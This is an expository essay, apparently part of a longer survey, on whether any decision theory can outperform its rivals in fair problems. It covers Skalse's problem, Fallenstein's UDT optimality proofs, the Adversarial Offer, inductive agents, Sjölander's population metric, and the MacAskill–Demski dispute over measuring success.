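Skalse's last reply is that XDT might give the right advice in DP(XDT) even though followers of YDT earn more. When people have incomplete information, the rational choice often doesn't turn out best. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is irrational even if the ticket wins. A commenter on *ldt and everything else can be irrational* uses the same comparison to reject the idea that an agent who earns more in a particular case is more rational.

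Skalse admits that the lottery comparison doesn't apply directly to DP(XDT). A ticket buyer can't work out from what she knows which number will come up. But a player in DP(XDT) knows the rule used to fill the boxes, and what XDT permits is a matter of logic, so the contents of the opaque box follow from what she already knows.

He thinks it is better to argue from what XDT's own followers can get. They get $1,000 if XDT permits only the transparent box, and no other verdict would guarantee them as much, so arguably XDT should permit only that box. On this view, XDT's followers earn less than someone else in DP(XDT), but XDT's verdict is not mistaken.

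The standard in this argument is how much XDT's followers get, not how far they fall behind others. The two measures can favor different choices. If a full opaque box held $1,000,000 and XDT permitted only the transparent box, its followers would get $1,000, which is $999,000 less than YDT's followers would get. If XDT permitted only the opaque box, its followers would be only $1,000 behind but would get nothing. A theory designed to minimize the gap would therefore leave its followers poorer.

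*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that "amount of utility achieved", the criterion that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares, is underspecified. DP(XDT) supports this objection, because the criterion could compare what a theory's followers earn with what other agents earn, or with what the followers would have earned if their theory had given a different verdict.

Skalse sees a difficulty with this answer too. Even if a follower of XDT is right to take the transparent box, a follower of YDT does not seem wrong to take the opaque one, since she can work out that it holds $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. That is strange, because a decision theory is supposed to determine what is rational in an agent's situation, and both agents face the same boxes and the same rule.

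One way out is to judge theories and choices separately. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that CDT is about which action is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT are about which decision algorithm is most rational across all situations. A good algorithm can then lead to a bad action. In DP(XDT), XDT would then give the best verdict it could, but its follower would still take the worse box. We would no longer need two standards for the same choice, but we would have to admit that a follower of XDT acts irrationally by following good advice.

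Skalse doesn't try to explain how rationality could depend on the agent's theory. He suspects that any explanation would amount to saying that followers of XDT and YDT face different problems. If the opaque box is the right choice for one agent and the wrong choice for the other, something about their situations must differ. The boxes and the observations are the same, so the most obvious difference is in what each agent can infer from her own choice. This is the difference in beliefs that he has already considered.

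FDT offers another candidate, which does not involve beliefs. Under FDT, a follower of XDT determines both her own action and the contents of the opaque box, while a follower of YDT determines only her own action. This is true even if neither agent knows which theory she follows, so it also distinguishes the two agents in the 80% example. Skalse would still be right that this answer amounts to saying the problems are different, but none of his three kinds of equivalence captures this difference.

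On this view, the fair comparison is between a follower of XDT in DP(XDT) and a follower of YDT in DP(YDT). Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a similar matching game for Fiona and Carl, and Skalse's recipe supplies one automatically. Under this comparison, theories that permit only the transparent box in their own problems do better than those that permit only the opaque one. A follower of CDT would reject the comparison, because she doesn't think her choice determines what someone has already put in a box.

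## Weaker standards a decision theory can meet, up to 2026

If no decision theory's followers earn the most in every fair problem, a theory's defender can still hold it to a weaker standard. Decision theorists proposed several such standards between 2015 and 2026 that are compatible with Skalse's argument.

### Doing best with the right axiom

Fallenstein proved a positive result about Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of UDT the day after describing the "evil" problems, in which a theory's own followers get only the second-best outcome. In Slepnev's version, the agent ranks the possible outcomes and looks for a proof that one of her actions leads to the best outcome. If she finds one, she takes that action. Otherwise she looks for a proof about the second-best outcome, and so on down the list. If she finds no proof, she takes a default action.

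Fallenstein lets this agent add one axiom to Peano arithmetic. The theorem covers every "provably extensional" problem, meaning one where arithmetic proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For each of these problems, there is a true axiom with which the agent does as well as any agent can.

The axiom lists the outcome of each action. With it, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. She also won't find a misleading proof first. If she could prove that she won't take action 2, she could also prove "if I take action 2, I get a fortune", because a conditional is true in logic when its first half is false. But she acts on the first proof of this kind that she finds. Since her axioms are true, she would then get the fortune, which is impossible if the fortune is better than every outcome on the list. So no such proof exists for any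 outcome better than the best available one.

This is consistent with the negative result because no single axiom suits every problem, even though each problem has one that does. An agent who adds an axiom follows a new theory, which has its own evil problem.

A commenter named Paul suggested a stronger version, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the proof. To do at least as well as a rival theory in a given problem, the agent only needs to be able to prove which action the rival leads to and what outcome that action brings, rather than the whole list. As she works down from the best outcome, she either reaches the rival's outcome and takes the rival's action, or has already stopped at an outcome at least as good.

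Fallenstein and a colleague, Marcello, then found that the axiom doesn't have to mention the problem, because a strong enough statement that arithmetic is consistent is sufficient. In the earlier evil problem, a follower of the theory T chooses action 1 because she finds no proof in favour of action 2, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that she will choose action 1. Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can prove it, so an agent with that axiom knows that action 2 brings the best outcome and takes it. In the evil problem for her own theory, this agent would need a further axiom stating that her enlarged system is also consistent. This continues without end, and each agent loses in a problem that an agent with one more consistency axiom solves.

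The theorem is about UDT alone. It doesn't show that formal versions of CDT or EDT would fail the same test.

### Avoiding voluntary losses

Oesterheld and Conitzer set a standard that doesn't compare an agent with rivals: she shouldn't lose money when she could have walked away without losing any. No agent in DP(XDT) violates this standard, however much richer the rival gets, but agents who follow CDT violate it in a problem called the Adversarial Offer.

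A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, respectively. The seller fills each box unless she predicted he would buy it, so he thinks box 1 is full with probability 1 − p₁ and box 2 with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one of them is at most 1/2. He therefore thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to hold $3, and expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. Under CDT, he buys a box. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty, so his average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25.

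A follower of EDT does the second calculation before choosing, because buying a box is evidence that the seller expected him to buy it. The follower declines to buy and loses nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the same of other theories that lead to one-boxing, including FDT.

The second box in the Adversarial Offer ensures that a follower of CDT buys one. Suppose we subtract $1,000 from every payoff in DP(CDT), so that an agent can either walk away with nothing or pay $1,000 for an opaque box that holds $2,000 or nothing. A follower of CDT pays $1,000 for an empty box if they think it more than 50% likely to be full, but walks away if they think it less than 50% likely. In the Adversarial Offer, at least one box looks worth buying whatever the buyer believes.

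Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

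The seller can profit from a causal decision theorist even if she predicts his choice only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can offer a prize of $2.02. One of the boxes then seems worth at least a cent more than it costs, but the buyer loses about a cent on average. He could toss a coin that she can't predict, but if she can see him do so, she can empty both boxes. CDT then recommends against tossing the coin.

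Another reply is to have a follower of CDT consider several probability distributions instead of one and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. In the Adversarial Offer, each box is probably empty under at least one of these distributions, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that earns $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The Adversarial Offer is therefore a strong objection to orthodox CDT but not to every theory that leads to two-boxing.

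EDT passes this test but has trouble with choices spread over time. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would pay beforehand to bind herself to one-boxing, but would take both boxes once she saw their contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think this is serious, since seeing the contents changes what her choice is evidence for. But in 2015 Conitzer had published a scheme that guarantees a loss for followers of EDT, based on a puzzle about someone who wakes without remembering whether she has woken before.

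### Learning from repeated choices

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by its long-run results over a sequence of problems. One of their examples, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, is a choice between two options. One gives a reward of 1/2 for certain. The other gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this problem, and 0 otherwise.

These payoffs, multiplied by $2,000, are the ones in Skalse's problem. His rule refers to a fixed theory, whoever is playing, but this one refers to the player herself. Anyone who takes the risky option here gets 0, so no rival can collect the larger prize.

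In each round, an agent chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get. She also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call her a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates are no higher on average than her rewards.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than she estimates, she keeps testing it by following its advice. She may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

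In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 1/2" always yields the reward it promises. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, after which her estimates never fall below 1/2. Her average reward must then reach 1/2 too, which requires her to take the sure option almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 yields 0 whenever she tests it. She must keep testing it occasionally but may reject it in all other rounds.

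More generally, if she can easily identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, her average reward will eventually be at least that high. She therefore learns not to lose money in a repeated Adversarial Offer. She also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that such agents generally agree with EDT.

If someone set up Skalse's boxes according to her own verdict in each round, she would learn to take the $1,000. She would still meet the standard, even though a rival with the same boxes would get $2,000. If the boxes depended on EDT's verdict instead, and EDT permitted only the transparent box, she would learn to take the opaque box because it always paid $2,000.

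Many theories of learning use a stricter measure called regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best single option in hindsight. An agent who always takes the sure option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer earns 1/2 per round. The risky option would have paid 1 in every round, so her regret is 1/2 per round. If she alternates between the options, she earns only 1/4 per round on average, while either option alone would have averaged 1/2 over the same rounds. Her regret falls to 1/4, the lowest possible, even though she earns half as much as before. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a requirement partly for this reason.

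Their own standard applies only to the long run. An agent can meet it even after any finite number of bad choices, so it doesn't determine what an agent who faces Newcomb's problem only once should do.

### Average earnings across a population

In June 2026, Sjölander proposed comparing theories from the standpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide. His metric, E(U(d)), is the average utility a population would have if an intervention made everyone in it follow the theory d.

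He also introduces personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent chooses the act she expects to be best for her in particular. He defines CDT in terms of an act's average effect across the population. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people, abstaining suits the other 40%, and people get 1 for doing what suits them and 0 otherwise. Followers of CDT would all smoke and average 0.6. Followers of PDT who knew what suited them would average 1.

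Sjölander proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory on this metric, given two assumptions:

- **Correct beliefs:** followers of a theory are right about the quantities that it requires them to compare. Followers of PDT, for instance, know what each act would bring them.
- **No direct effect:** a theory affects its followers' utility only through the acts they choose.

Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. But Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory people follow. Let x be the $1,000, z the $1,000,000, and Δ the increase in the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. If everyone switches from EDT to CDT, each person gains x by taking both boxes but loses zΔ on average, because more of the opaque boxes are empty. So CDT beats EDT if Δ is less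 than x/z, which is 0.001.

If the predictor relies only on people's age and education, changing their decision theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT is ahead by $1,000. If their decision theory completely determines her predictions, Δ is 1 and EDT is ahead by $999,000.

Sjölander doesn't discuss FDT, but the metric applies to an objection the philosopher William MacAskill raises in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She isn't modelling anyone's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes. MacAskill counts this against FDT because one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction. On Sjölander's metric, taking both boxes is the better choice, since changing people's decision theory doesn't change their nationality, and Δ is therefore 0.

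Sjölander's theorem does not conflict with Skalse's argument, because the theorem assumes correct beliefs, which PDT's followers cannot have in Skalse's problem. Suppose everyone faces two boxes whose contents depend on PDT and on its followers' beliefs. If the opaque box is full, a follower with correct beliefs values it at $2,000. PDT then permits only that box, so it must be empty. If the opaque box is empty, she values it at $0. PDT then permits only the transparent box, so the opaque one must be full. Both cases are contradictory, so her beliefs cannot be correct.

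The other assumption holds here, because a player's theory affects her earnings only through the box she takes. But PDT can lose on Sjölander's own metric if its followers' beliefs are incorrect. If those beliefs lead them all to take the same box, a population that took the other box would earn $1,000 more per person.

### What "outperforms" means

Skalse's argument doesn't affect the claims that Yudkowsky and Soares make for FDT about particular problems. They write that followers of CDT do worse than followers of FDT in Newcomb's problem, that followers of EDT do worse in the smoking lesion problem, and that both do worse in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her afterwards.

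Yudkowsky and Soares also write that FDT "does appear to be superior to CDT and EDT" in all fair problems. DP(FDT) is fair by their informal definition, yet a follower of FDT can know what both boxes hold and still take the $1,000, while followers of CDT and EDT with the same knowledge take the $2,000. To keep the general claim, they would need a definition of fairness that excludes DP(FDT) but not Newcomb's problem.

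There is also disagreement about what to measure. MacAskill finds several measures in their paper, including what followers of FDT earn, what they would earn on average if a problem were repeated, and what they would earn in other possible worlds. He thinks the most common is the utility an agent would get over her lifetime by using a theory. But that depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, she would do better with any other theory.

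Abram Demski replied that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is that its followers get the highest expected value according to the probabilities they held before observing anything. In DP(UDT), a follower of UDT chooses the better of her two policies, so the case doesn't refute this claim, even though a rival gets $2,000.

MacAskill's "Bomb" case shows why others reject that standard. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100, while Left is free but contains a bomb if a predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and has left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. FDT still leads the agent to take Left and burn to death, because agents who choose Left almost never find a bomb there and so save $100. Demski defends the choice by arguing that we should count all the outcomes that were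 possible when the predictor made its prediction. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain what each box will bring should take the better one.

The definition of fairness raises a similar dispute. Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

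Oesterheld argued in a blog post that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, and that choosing one is probably as hard as choosing a theory. He thought plausible metrics could easily be matched with plausible theories. Newcomb's problem supports his view. If we compare the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing wins, as EDT implies. If we ask what people would earn on average if an intervention set their act, two-boxing wins, as CDT implies. If the intervention sets their decision theory instead, the winner depends on Δ. Someone who claims that FDT or UDT outperforms CDT therefore has to say in which problem and by which metric. A two-boxer can agree that one-boxers earn more on average in Newcomb's problem but deny that this is the right metric.
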